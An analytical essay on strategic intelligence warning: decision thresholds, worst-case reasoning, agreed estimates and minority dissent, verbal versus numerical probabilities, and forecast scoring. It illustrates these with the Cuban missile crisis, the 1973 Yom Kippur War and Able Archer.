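*Probability Forecasting II*, a University of Utah lecture for meteorology students, divides the work between forecaster and client. The forecaster supplies accurate probabilities, while the client sets the ratio of the cost of protection to the possible loss and acts if the probability exceeds it.

The case for giving officials the same role in warning is that they answer for the consequences and know more about the other demands on money and troops. They must also weigh the danger of provocation. Grabo accepts that policy-makers may have good reasons to be more restrained than intelligence staff would like, because mobilisation is expensive and alarms the public. She writes that in a nuclear crisis the fear of provoking war could outweigh the fear of a surprise attack.

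The division cannot be complete, because an official cannot set a threshold for a threat that nobody has mentioned. Analysts therefore need some discretion over what to investigate and report. They should follow the officials' view of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, and ask if they don't know it. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst knows the decision-maker's preferences and has adopted them, but officials may never have stated their preferences, and several officials may disagree. They can at least agree in advance on some warnings they always want to receive, such as any credible report of a stolen nuclear weapon. Collection managers can then decide which searches are worth the aircraft and staff.

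Whoever sets the thresholds, the analyst should not change the probability to reflect the stakes. Suppose Y's analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent but reports 50 per cent so that the official will take it seriously. Y can either send reinforcements or order a full mobilisation, which would cost 5 units and avert 80 per cent of the loss. At 50 per cent, mobilisation looks slightly better than reinforcement. At the true 5 per cent, reinforcement saves 0.5 units on average, while mobilisation loses 3. The official has already allowed for the size of the loss, so the analyst's exaggeration counts it twice.

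An official who suspects exaggeration cannot easily correct for it. One analyst may have doubled the probability, another multiplied it by ten, and a third reported it honestly. If the official discounts all three, the honest warning may fall below the threshold. The same objection applies to an analyst who understates the probability for fear that the official will overreact.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) calls for identifying likelihoods and consequences separately and then considering them together. "Consequence neglect" means concentrating on how likely each possibility is and giving too little thought to the harm it would do, and "probability neglect" is the opposite mistake. The paper criticises a training text that tells analysts to rank hypotheses by credibility and concentrate on those at the top, because an unlikely war may deserve more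 attention than a likely border incident. An analyst can say that an attack is unlikely but would be disastrous, without adjusting either judgment to fit the other.

### Worst cases and the one percent doctrine

Analysts can set a low threshold for catastrophic threats without always assuming the worst. Grabo regards assuming the worst as a way of avoiding difficult judgments, and she calls the idea that this is the purpose of warning "totally erroneous". But in the same passage she writes that some dangers call for action even at a low probability. Her example is evidence, "however tenuous", that terrorists have acquired a nuclear weapon and are preparing to detonate it in an American city.

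Both positions are reasonable because worst-case reporting is different from a low threshold for warning. An analyst who reports a 3 per cent chance of disaster has estimated a probability, and the official can decide whether to act on it. An analyst who assumes that the most alarming explanation is true has stopped estimating how likely it is. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, a senior American intelligence official argued for taking the worst-case view of Romania too, even though this time there was almost no evidence of Soviet troops gathering on the border.

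The best-known official statement of worst-case reasoning is probably the "one percent doctrine", a phrase from the title of a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. According to Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

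A 1 per cent threshold is sensible when a response averts a hundred times as much loss as it costs. Questioning a few scientists to prevent a nuclear explosion would easily meet that condition. Cheney was talking about the response and did not ask analysts to report a certainty. The mistake is to choose the same response at a probability of 1 per cent as at 100. If an attack were certain, Y could justify spending up to 30 units on a measure that averted 30 units of loss. At a probability of 1 per cent, it should spend no more than 0.3.

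The doctrine also depends on estimates that analysts may be unable to make. Few could reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented plot from a 0.1 per cent chance, although the decision to respond depends on that difference. If analysts presume that a threat is real until it is proved otherwise, as they did with Iraqi weapons, almost any suspicion will meet the threshold.

The formula seems to imply that an unlimited loss would justify any expense at any probability above zero, because C/(eL) approaches zero as L grows. A government could not apply this rule consistently, because it can imagine many such disasters and would exhaust its resources on the first few. It would also have to consider that its own response might cause the disaster it fears.

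The version with provocation solves part of the problem. If the response can cause the same loss it is meant to prevent, then as L grows the threshold approaches q/(e + q) rather than zero, because a larger loss strengthens both the case for preventing the war and the case against provoking it. With Y's figures, the threshold falls from 6.5 per cent towards a limit of about 3.2 per cent. This does not help where a response carries no such danger. In those cases officials need a limit on how large a loss they will enter in the calculation, and a minimum quality of evidence for the probability.

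### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, announced a worldwide intelligence operation to detect preparations for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence.

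Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs of a planned attack, such as lights on at night in government buildings, unusual movements of senior officials and drives to collect blood. Some of these were reasonable indicators, but lights may be on at night only because cleaners are working. According to Gordievsky, many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. If they would have sent such reports whether or not the West was planning an attack, the reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moscow still treated them as grounds for concern.

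In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise the Soviet Union placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

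Historians disagree about how close this came to war. An American presidential advisory board reviewed the intelligence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Gordievsky also described serious alarm in Moscow. American intelligence agencies, however, had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who used archives from the former Soviet bloc, argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth. In his account, RYaN was still at an early stage and Soviet intelligence knew that Able Archer was an exercise.

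A government might put aircraft on alert as a precaution without expecting an attack, so the alert does not settle the dispute. Gordievsky could report what Moscow asked of its officers in London, but he was not present when Soviet leaders discussed the danger. Miles's evidence is a good reason to doubt that they were about to launch a nuclear strike. It is harder to rule out that some commanders were frightened enough for an American response to matter.

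People such as Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for American air forces in Europe, were responsible for that response. When he learned of the Soviet alert, he advised against raising the American one. Raising it would have cost little money and might have protected some aircraft, but Soviet officers were looking for that kind of preparation. The advisory board thought the officers in charge had made the right choice by instinct. Nobody had told them how seriously Moscow might take the exercise, so they had little basis for estimating the risk of provoking an attack.

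## Agreed estimates and the fate of minority warnings

An official needs a probability before comparing a threat with a warning threshold. In Washington, a committee often supplied it. When analysts in several agencies disagreed, their representatives negotiated a single text for the official. Grabo thought this process often weakened warnings, and that the analysts who lost the argument had more often than not been right.

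### Drafting by agreement

Sherman Kent headed the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body responsible for the agencies' joint forecasts, from 1952 to 1967. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) he describes an assembly line of eight or more stages. Research offices in the armed services and the State Department contributed material, the board's staff wrote a draft, and agency representatives reviewed it in a series of meetings before their chiefs approved it. They were supposed to produce the best judgment they could agree on or, failing that, to identify who disagreed. A dissenting agency chief could record a different view in a footnote.

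Some disagreements disappeared before the drafting began. The board could not read every report, so it relied on the specialists who had handled each one first. Kent admits that a valuable report could be discredited because its early readers did not believe it.

Negotiators could soften the wording until everyone accepted it. Grabo gives the example "It is possible that the adversary is considering an attack", which analysts can accept whether they think an attack likely or unlikely. Negotiators could also settle on a middle position. Suppose two analysts put the chance of an attack by state X at 70 per cent and two put it at 10. An agreed estimate of "about 40 per cent" would match none of their views, and the official reading it could not tell that half of them expect an attack.

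The text might also leave out why the analysts disagreed. Perhaps the two at 70 per cent believe a report that X has secretly stocked field hospitals, and the other two doubt it or have never seen it. An official who knew this could order somebody to check the report.

Analysts also weakened their own warnings. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, Grabo asked a capable senior officer why the agencies had been unable to call an invasion even probable. He said it was the fear of being wrong, and she agreed. An analyst who predicts an attack that never comes is on record as mistaken, while one who fails to predict an attack can always say there was too little evidence.

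Grabo acknowledges that reasonable people who review all the facts together may resolve their differences, and that a divided answer gives little help to an official who has to act. She concedes that agreed positions are probably right more often than not, "perhaps far more often than not", but she objects to agreement on paper when the analysts still disagree.

Footnotes are a poor remedy because they record disagreements between agencies, whereas in Grabo's experience the minority was usually spread across all of them. Suppose four agencies have ten analysts each, and three analysts in each agency expect an attack. These twelve are outnumbered seven to three in every agency, so all four agencies can approve a reassuring text without a footnote. If ten of the twelve worked in the same agency, its chief would probably dissent.

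### Cuba in 1962

American analysts noticed several oddities in Soviet behaviour early in 1962. The Soviet Union seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year, for no obvious reason. One group of analysts covered the Soviet Union and Berlin, and another covered Latin America. Neither group saw until shortly before the discovery of the missiles that the expectation about Berlin might be connected to Cuba. In September the Soviet Union announced an extraordinary increase in the readiness of its forces. Grabo thinks this probably coincided with the arrival of the first strategic missiles in Cuba, but analysts made the connection only afterwards.

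On 1 August the agencies had judged it unlikely that the Soviet bloc would equip Cuba for "major independent military operations", according to a review published by the National Security Archive. Soviet arms deliveries then rose steeply. On 29 August an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed anti-aircraft missile sites under construction.

McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Kennedy that he suspected offensive missiles were coming, and left the next day for a month's honeymoon in France. From there he argued by cable that anti-aircraft missiles could keep American aircraft away, and that the Soviet Union could then bring in nuclear missiles unseen. On 16 September he told his deputy to study "the prospect of secret importation and placement of several Soviet MRBMs" (medium-range ballistic missiles). JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* quotes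 the cable.

Three days later the agency chiefs approved a special estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They judged that the main purpose of the build-up was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from ballistic missiles in Cuba, but wrote that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely.

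The board had no direct evidence of strategic missiles, so it reasoned from past Soviet behavior. Kent recalls that the Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and that Americans were already angry about a communist government in Cuba. The board assumed the Soviet leaders knew this and would not take such a great risk. It also rejected the easier courses of assuming the worst or listing possibilities without choosing between them.

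The chiefs approved the estimate unanimously while McCone was abroad. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Grabo quotes, suspected that they were also sensitive to what the president wanted to hear. On 13 September Kennedy had said publicly that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, and his officials were telling Congress much the same. Kent insisted that the board had weighed the evidence with open minds. Allison and Kent may both be right, because people can examine evidence honestly and still be slower to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

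Better evidence began to arrive almost at once. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) describes two reports from human sources that the CIA sent out on 21 September. One was the first credible report that Soviet missiles might be in Cuba, and in the other a senior Cuban official boasted that his country had atomic weapons. Of more than a thousand reports, the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts reconsider, but none of those two or three had arrived by 19 September.

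In September, officials restricted flights over Cuba because they feared losing an aircraft to the new anti-aircraft missiles. McCone had foreseen a similar difficulty. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the ballistic missile sites, and analysts identified them the next day.

The CIA's own volume, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the September estimate one of the greatest blunders in the history of American estimates. Kent's defence was that the Soviet leaders had misjudged the United States, and that the board had judged the American reaction correctly. This explains the error, but it also shows that the board's reasoning was weak in assuming the Soviet leaders knew, as the board did, how the United States would react. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, points out that Kent was well aware of such mental traps and concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

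Grabo reports that a later study applied Bayes' theorem to the evidence analysts had possessed. It put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September, and at even by the end of the first week of October. By that calculation the board was right that missiles were unlikely. But odds a little longer than 3 to 1 against would still mean a chance of more than 20 per cent, and officials would surely have wanted to know of such a chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba. They could not tell from the wording of the estimate whether the chance was 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

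Including McCone's argument would have helped even if the board still rejected it, because the argument gave Kennedy a specific reason to order more reconnaissance.

### Whether minorities are usually right

Cuba fits Grabo's claim well. In the monograph, Grabo writes that there has probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right, and that "More often than not, it has been the minority that was right." The first statement is almost certainly true, but it is weak evidence of anyone's skill. Suppose an agency has fifty analysts who know nothing, and each raises an alarm at random in one month out of twenty. In any month there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them predicts an attack, so after a surprise attack, investigators would very likely find somebody who predicted it.

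Grabo's evidence for the second statement comes mainly from failures, cases where the agreed judgment was wrong. If the majority predicted no attack and one came, anyone who had warned of it was right by definition. To judge minorities fairly, we also need the cases where the majority was right.

Suppose the agencies face 100 crises and judge each time that no attack is coming. They are wrong ten times, and a minority warned all ten times. The minority also warned in 30 of the 90 crises that ended without an attack. Its warnings were therefore right in 10 cases out of 40, or 25 per cent, while the agreed judgment was right in 90 out of 100. Someone who studied only the ten failures would conclude that the minority was always right. Nobody has compiled the real figures, and when a crisis ends quietly, people have little reason to look for those who were wrongly alarmed.

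But the minority in this example still deserves a hearing, because its warnings come true a quarter of the time and State Y had reason to reinforce its border at a probability of only 6.5 per cent. Grabo's argument doesn't require the minority to be right more often than the majority, only often enough to change what an official should do.

Her claim also applies only to experienced analysts who knew all the available information. She contrasted them with senior people and presumed experts who had not had time to read it. If a minority has read reports that the majority has not, that is a good reason to give its views more weight. Otherwise, the fact that few people hold an opinion is not evidence for it.

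### What happens when forecasts are averaged

Grabo's distrust of consensus seems to conflict with much research on forecasting, in which the average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. The reason is partly arithmetic. If three analysts put the chance of an attack at 70, 40 and 15 per cent, their average is about 42. The error of each forecast is the square of the gap between it and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0.

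| | 70% | 40% | 15% | Mean of the three errors | Error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack comes | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| No attack comes | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Whichever outcome occurs, the average forecast has a smaller error than the three analysts have on average, as it does whenever forecasters disagree. But in each row at least one analyst does better than the average forecast, and not the same analyst both times. People remember the analyst who said 70 per cent after a single surprise, but few analysts are on the right side of the average every time over many questions.

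The largest test began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events with a fixed deadline. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working. Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared these methods using more than 2,000 forecasters and found that people who worked in teams did better than the average of people who forecast alone.

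Discussion therefore does not have to make a forecast worse. Members of these teams shared information and argued, but each still entered a personal probability and received a score for it, and nobody had to approve a common text. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that some individuals were also consistently better than the crowd. The project put the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, which continued to do very well in the second. Their reputation rested on a record of all their forecasts, including the bad ones, and that record is missing for Grabo's minorities.

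Researchers also found that averaged forecasts were often too cautious and became more accurate when moved further from 50 per cent. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, tested a formula that makes this adjustment on more than 1,300 people's forecasts about 69 events. It outperformed several standard ways of combining forecasts. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations for this caution in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, someone who ought to say 95 per cent can err upwards by only five points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Second, forecasters stay closer to 50 per cent because each knows only part of the evidence.

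Bayes' rule illustrates the second explanation. Three analysts start at even odds, and each has an independent report that is three times as likely if X is planning an attack as if it is not. Each estimates a 75 per cent probability that X is planning an attack, so their average is also 75 per cent. An analyst with all three reports would multiply the odds by 27 and estimate 96 per cent. If all three analysts had read the same report, the average of 75 per cent would need no adjustment.

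For rare threats, pushing the average away from 50 per cent can be a serious mistake. Suppose three analysts start at 5 per cent, and each has a separate report that multiplies the odds by four, so each estimates 17 per cent. An analyst with all three reports would estimate 77 per cent. But a formula that squares the odds would raise an average of 75 per cent to 90 and lower one of 17 per cent to about 4. The average should move away from the analysts' common starting point of 5 per cent. An agency can do this only if it knows where its analysts started and which reports they had in common.

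The tournament is also only a partial guide to warning. Its questions had clear answers within a limited time, and forecasters could practise on dozens of them. Few concerned an adversary trying to deceive the forecasters, and averaging forecasts does not correct the error if everyone has believed the same cover story.

### Reporting the combined figure and the spread

The research on averaging does not justify the kind of consensus Grabo complained about. Committee members who negotiate a sentence may give way to rank, fatigue or whoever objects most stubbornly. Averaging the probabilities that people wrote down before the negotiation gives the minority's view weight in proportion to its numbers. In the case of the four agencies, the twelve alarmed analysts would noticeably raise the combined figure, even though none of their chiefs would write a footnote.

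The Delphi procedure was one early method agencies had for collecting opinions. Participants give their judgments anonymously, see what the others said, and may then revise their own. Grabo thought it protected people who were afraid of their superiors, but she warned that it could let too many people vote on a question they had not studied, and that it still drew opinions towards a norm.

A report can give the combined figure together with the spread and the reason for it. An official who sees only the combined figure will not know that there is anything to check. Of the four analysts who disagree about the field hospitals, two put the probability at 70 per cent and two at 10. At their average of 40 per cent, and leaving aside the risk of provocation, sending reinforcements and mobilising fully would each save Y 11 units of loss on average. If Y could first find out whether the hospitals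 exist, it would mobilise if they did, because the probability would be 70 per cent, and only reinforce if they did not, because it would be 10. With an even chance of each result, the average saving rises to 12.5 units. Checking is therefore worth up to 1.5 units, provided the delay does no harm.

### Devil's advocates and dissent channels

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes what he is saying. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with ordinary expert advice. The experiments were mostly laboratory exercises in business planning, so they are weak evidence about intelligence work.

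Sincere disagreement seems to be more useful than assigned disagreement. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which someone sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played the part. Sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate tested. One likely reason is that colleagues can dismiss an argument more easily when they know someone was assigned to make it. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973 and still had one when Hamas attacked in October 2023. That failure shows that having such a unit is not enough to prevent surprise, though it does not show that the unit was useless.

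A dissent channel lets people who disagree write to the top of the organisation without their superiors' approval. The American State Department has had one since 1971. Twenty-three members of the embassy in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Senior officials had read the cable, but its effect is hard to judge because the government was already preparing evacuation flights. The public learned of the cable only because Kabul fell. Most dissent cables stay confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many were wrong.

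Such channels also work only if people are willing to use them. Grabo observed that analysts who disagreed with recognised experts and their own superiors felt strong pressure to conform, even in agencies that claimed to welcome dissent. She thought the most effective remedy was for the official to ask for minority views and the facts behind them. Asking takes very little effort, and it can bring out the views of the three analysts in each agency whose dissent would not be recorded in a footnote.

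## Stating the probability and checking it afterwards

An official who has heard both the majority and minority views still has to decide what to do, and usually wants a yes-or-no answer. Grabo found that officials accept in theory that no warning can be certain, but tend to forget this once a crisis begins. The more dangerous the action they may have to take, the more proof they want.

### Making sure the official knows

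Grabo's rule that a warning does not exist until the official knows he has been warned is partly a rule about writing. Busy officials may have time to read only the first paragraph, so an ominous phrase on the fourth page does not count as a warning. After a surprise, agencies sometimes searched weeks of their own publications for such phrases to show how well they had done.

Analysts and officials may also misjudge each other. Many people outside the intelligence services told Grabo they assumed that analysts exaggerate threats as a precaution. In her experience, analysts understated threats because their colleagues thought it unprofessional to sound alarmed. An analyst who thinks an attack is probable may therefore write that it is possible, and a reader who expects exaggeration may conclude that the attack is unlikely.

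The layout of an estimate can also influence its readers. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the American estimate of Iraqi weapons in 2002 opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgment. A two-paragraph box at the end of that section contained the objection that the evidence for a nuclear programme was not compelling. Readers were unlikely to miss the objection, but the layout could easily lead them to conclude that it did not matter much.

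### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel depended on reservists, and its plans assumed that intelligence would give about 48 hours' notice, enough time to call them up and send them to the front. The first warning that its leaders believed came only about ten hours before the attack.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and Scud missiles to deter Israeli attacks on Egypt, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. These assumptions were known as "the Concept". Copple describes how such expectations led Israel to look for the wrong signs. Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force on the ground, so Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, watched Egyptian airfields.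 But Egypt had decided that Israel's air defences were too strong, and planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal first.

Egypt also made its preparations look routine. Since the late 1960s it had held yearly exercises near the canal. About a week before the attack it announced that it was mobilising reservists for the latest one, then announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them.

Israel had already prepared for war that spring, although Zeira thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, and his standing rose, but one correct forecast was little evidence of how well he would judge the next crisis.

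By 5 October the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli military intelligence listed many alarming signs in a survey that day, but concluded that the probability of an Egyptian attack was "low" because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. The regular army went on high alert, but most reservists stayed at home. That night Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who was spying for Israel, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. The government began calling up reservists in the morning, and the attack came at about two in the afternoon.

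The intelligence service's judgment was not the only reason for the delay. Ikani (2025) writes in *Beyond the Binary* that Israeli leaders had received warnings but were reluctant to mobilise, because mobilising could encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would harm the Israeli economy.

A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed military intelligence for persisting in the Concept and explaining away the many signs of attack. It also criticised Zeira for assuring the army, without a sound basis, that he could give enough notice for a call-up. The commission recommended removing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, among others. It did not hold Prime Minister Golda Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, responsible. It wanted agencies outside military intelligence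 to do their own research, so that the government would hear more than one estimate.

Zeira's assurance was a forecast, and the army needed to know how likely it was to come true. If Israel had a 70 per cent chance of getting 48 hours' notice before an attack, a plan that depended on that notice would fail in three attacks out of ten. The word "low" did not give a figure either. A minister who took it to mean 1 per cent and a general who took it to mean 20 could both accept the survey, although those figures might justify very different preparations.

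### Why planners cannot count on unambiguous warning

Copple attended a series of planning discussions at which an American officer proposed that a military plan define "unambiguous warning". Everyone agreed, and each officer described what he or she would count as unambiguous. After more than ninety minutes of increasingly bitter argument, they disagreed more than when they had started.

In a later interview, Copple defined an unambiguous warning as knowing what will happen, when and how. With an ambiguous warning, one knows that something is coming but is unsure what or when. Copple argues that planners should treat unambiguous warning as "nice to have", because a government that waits for confirmation may not get it until it is attacked.

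Copple's two main cases, Israel in 1973 and Pearl Harbor, are both failures, so they cannot show how often clear notice arrives in time. But planners only need to accept that it may not arrive. Deciding what to do with an ambiguous warning is harder, because the term could describe anything from a 5 to a 90 per cent chance of an attack. Officials need to know roughly where in that range the analyst would put the probability.

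### Words and numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

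Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12 points. Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected, and the agencies did not formally adopt his scale. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, now has a similar scale, with seven ranges in its 2015 version.

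| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A shared scale helps only if readers know it. Grabo printed a list in which "probable" covered 60 to 90 per cent, so an attack with an 85 per cent chance was "probable" on her list but is "very likely" under the directive.

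Without a shared scale, people attach very different percentages to the same words of probability. Heuer describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers gave percentages for sentences that were identical except for those words. The officers largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about many other phrases. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on readers in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and understood them better when the sentence also gave the numerical range. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) found that including the range also helped readers understand the terms used in American intelligence. Putting the number beside the word therefore works better than relying on a table elsewhere in the document.

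When analysts state a probability in words, readers can also confuse how likely the event is with how serious it would be. Grabo noted that "cannot be totally discounted" conveys almost no information about most events, but that an official who read it about a nuclear attack on the United States would be extremely alarmed. With a number, that official would know whether the analyst meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

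In survey experiments by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017), national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received words. This result counts against some analysts' fear that officials will take a number for a fact and act rashly. But when the participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. The experiments therefore support giving officials numbers, provided the analysts who produce them have training and feedback.

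Grabo cared little whether an estimate was 65 or 75 per cent, and would rather have no percentage than one based on careless work. Small differences matter more at the lower end of the scale, where officials often have to decide about catastrophic threats. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent, which includes the 6.5 per cent at which state Y should reinforce its border. An official who hears only those words cannot tell whether the analyst's estimate is above or below that threshold.

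Fine distinctions between probabilities can also be informative. Friedman and other researchers (2018) took more than 888,000 forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won and rounded them to categories like those in the directive, which made the forecasts less accurate.

### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely an event is. Confidence, as American analysts use the term, is how good the basis is for the analyst's judgment of that probability, including the quality of the sources and how much the analyst has had to assume. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

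Copple's article shows how easily confidence is confused with probability. It describes agencies as assessing the probability of conflict at high, moderate or low confidence, and equates high confidence with unambiguous warning. But an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely, or low confidence in an estimate that it is 80 per cent likely. An official who takes "low confidence" in that estimate to mean "low probability" will make a serious mistake.

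Saying how much the estimate might change is also helpful. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of an attack by X at 30 per cent. The first has good sources throughout X's army and expects another week of searching to change the figure by only a few points. The second knows of one unchecked report, and thinks a search has a one-in-three chance of confirming it and raising the figure to 80 per cent, and a two-in-three chance of lowering the figure to 5 per cent. Both should report 30 per cent today, but the official has much more reason to order a search in the second case.

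In 1973 Israeli leaders needed to know what their intelligence service's judgment was based on. According to the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, Dayan and Elazar took the silence of secret listening devices in Egypt as reassuring evidence of peace. They did not know that the devices were silent mostly because Zeira had decided not to put them into full operation.

### Scoring a series of forecasts

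Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. It is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

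In the table, three analysts each assess the same 100 crises, ten of which end in an attack. The last column shows how much Y would save by reinforcing whenever that analyst's probability justified it. As before, reinforcing costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 30. This leaves out the risk of provocation.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% in every crisis | 0.10 | 0 |
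| B | 10% in every crisis | 0.09 | 200 |
| C | 40% in 20 crises, of which 8 end in attack; 2.5% in 80, of which 2 do | 0.07 | 220 |

B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only C can tell the more dangerous crises from the others. A's score is almost as good as B's, although A never warns anyone and is therefore useless to Y. The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally, however much harm they do, so a good score does not show that an analyst's warnings are valuable.

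Scoring can also encourage dishonesty. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise the idea that analysts should try to raise their "batting average". They give the example of an analyst in 2012 who believed there was a 60 per cent chance that Syria's President Assad would stay in power that year. If she gets one point for a correct yes-or-no prediction, she can expect 0.6 points by saying he will stay. If she divides the point honestly, 60 to 40, and receives the share she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.52. The Brier score, on which lower is better, avoids this problem. Her expected score is 0.24 if she honestly states 60 per cent and 0.40 if she claims certainty.

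David Mandel and Alan Barnes carried out the best-known test of a working intelligence service. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), they scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts used a scale that gave numerical values to their words for probability. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not. Senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones.

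The analysts' main error was too little confidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The error was larger for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policy. This partly fits Grabo's complaint that analysts warn too little. But underconfident analysts also overstate the probability of many events that never happen, so moving all their forecasts away from 50 per cent would strengthen some warnings and weaken others.

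In 2021, Mandel and Daniel Irwin reported similar results from a longer Canadian study, which helps confirm the earlier findings but covers the same country's service. American evidence is less favorable. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of the same questions, and found the market more accurate.

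These results make it harder to claim that nobody can forecast political events. They are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast surprise attacks, which make up very few of the questions an intelligence service answers. A service could score well across hundreds of forecasts even if it failed completely on the one that mattered most.

### Why single warnings resist scoring

Grabo thought few analysts met a real warning problem more than two or three times in a career. Suppose an analyst gives each of three crises a 10 per cent chance of ending in attack. If that figure is correct, there is a 73 per cent chance that none will. If the true figure is 30 per cent, there is still a 34 per cent chance that none will. Three crises without an attack are therefore only about twice as likely under the first figure as under the second. Even at the end of a career, there may be little evidence of whether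 the analyst's warnings were too weak.

Researchers sometimes try to work out afterwards what the probability should have been. One study applied Bayes' theorem to the evidence available before China's intervention in Korea and put the odds of a major intervention at 3 to 1 in favour by mid-November 1950. Grabo thought the best-informed warning analysts would have given odds as high as 5 to 1. Nobody recorded odds at the time, so her claim cannot be checked. She also warned that later studies tend to leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts had to deal with.

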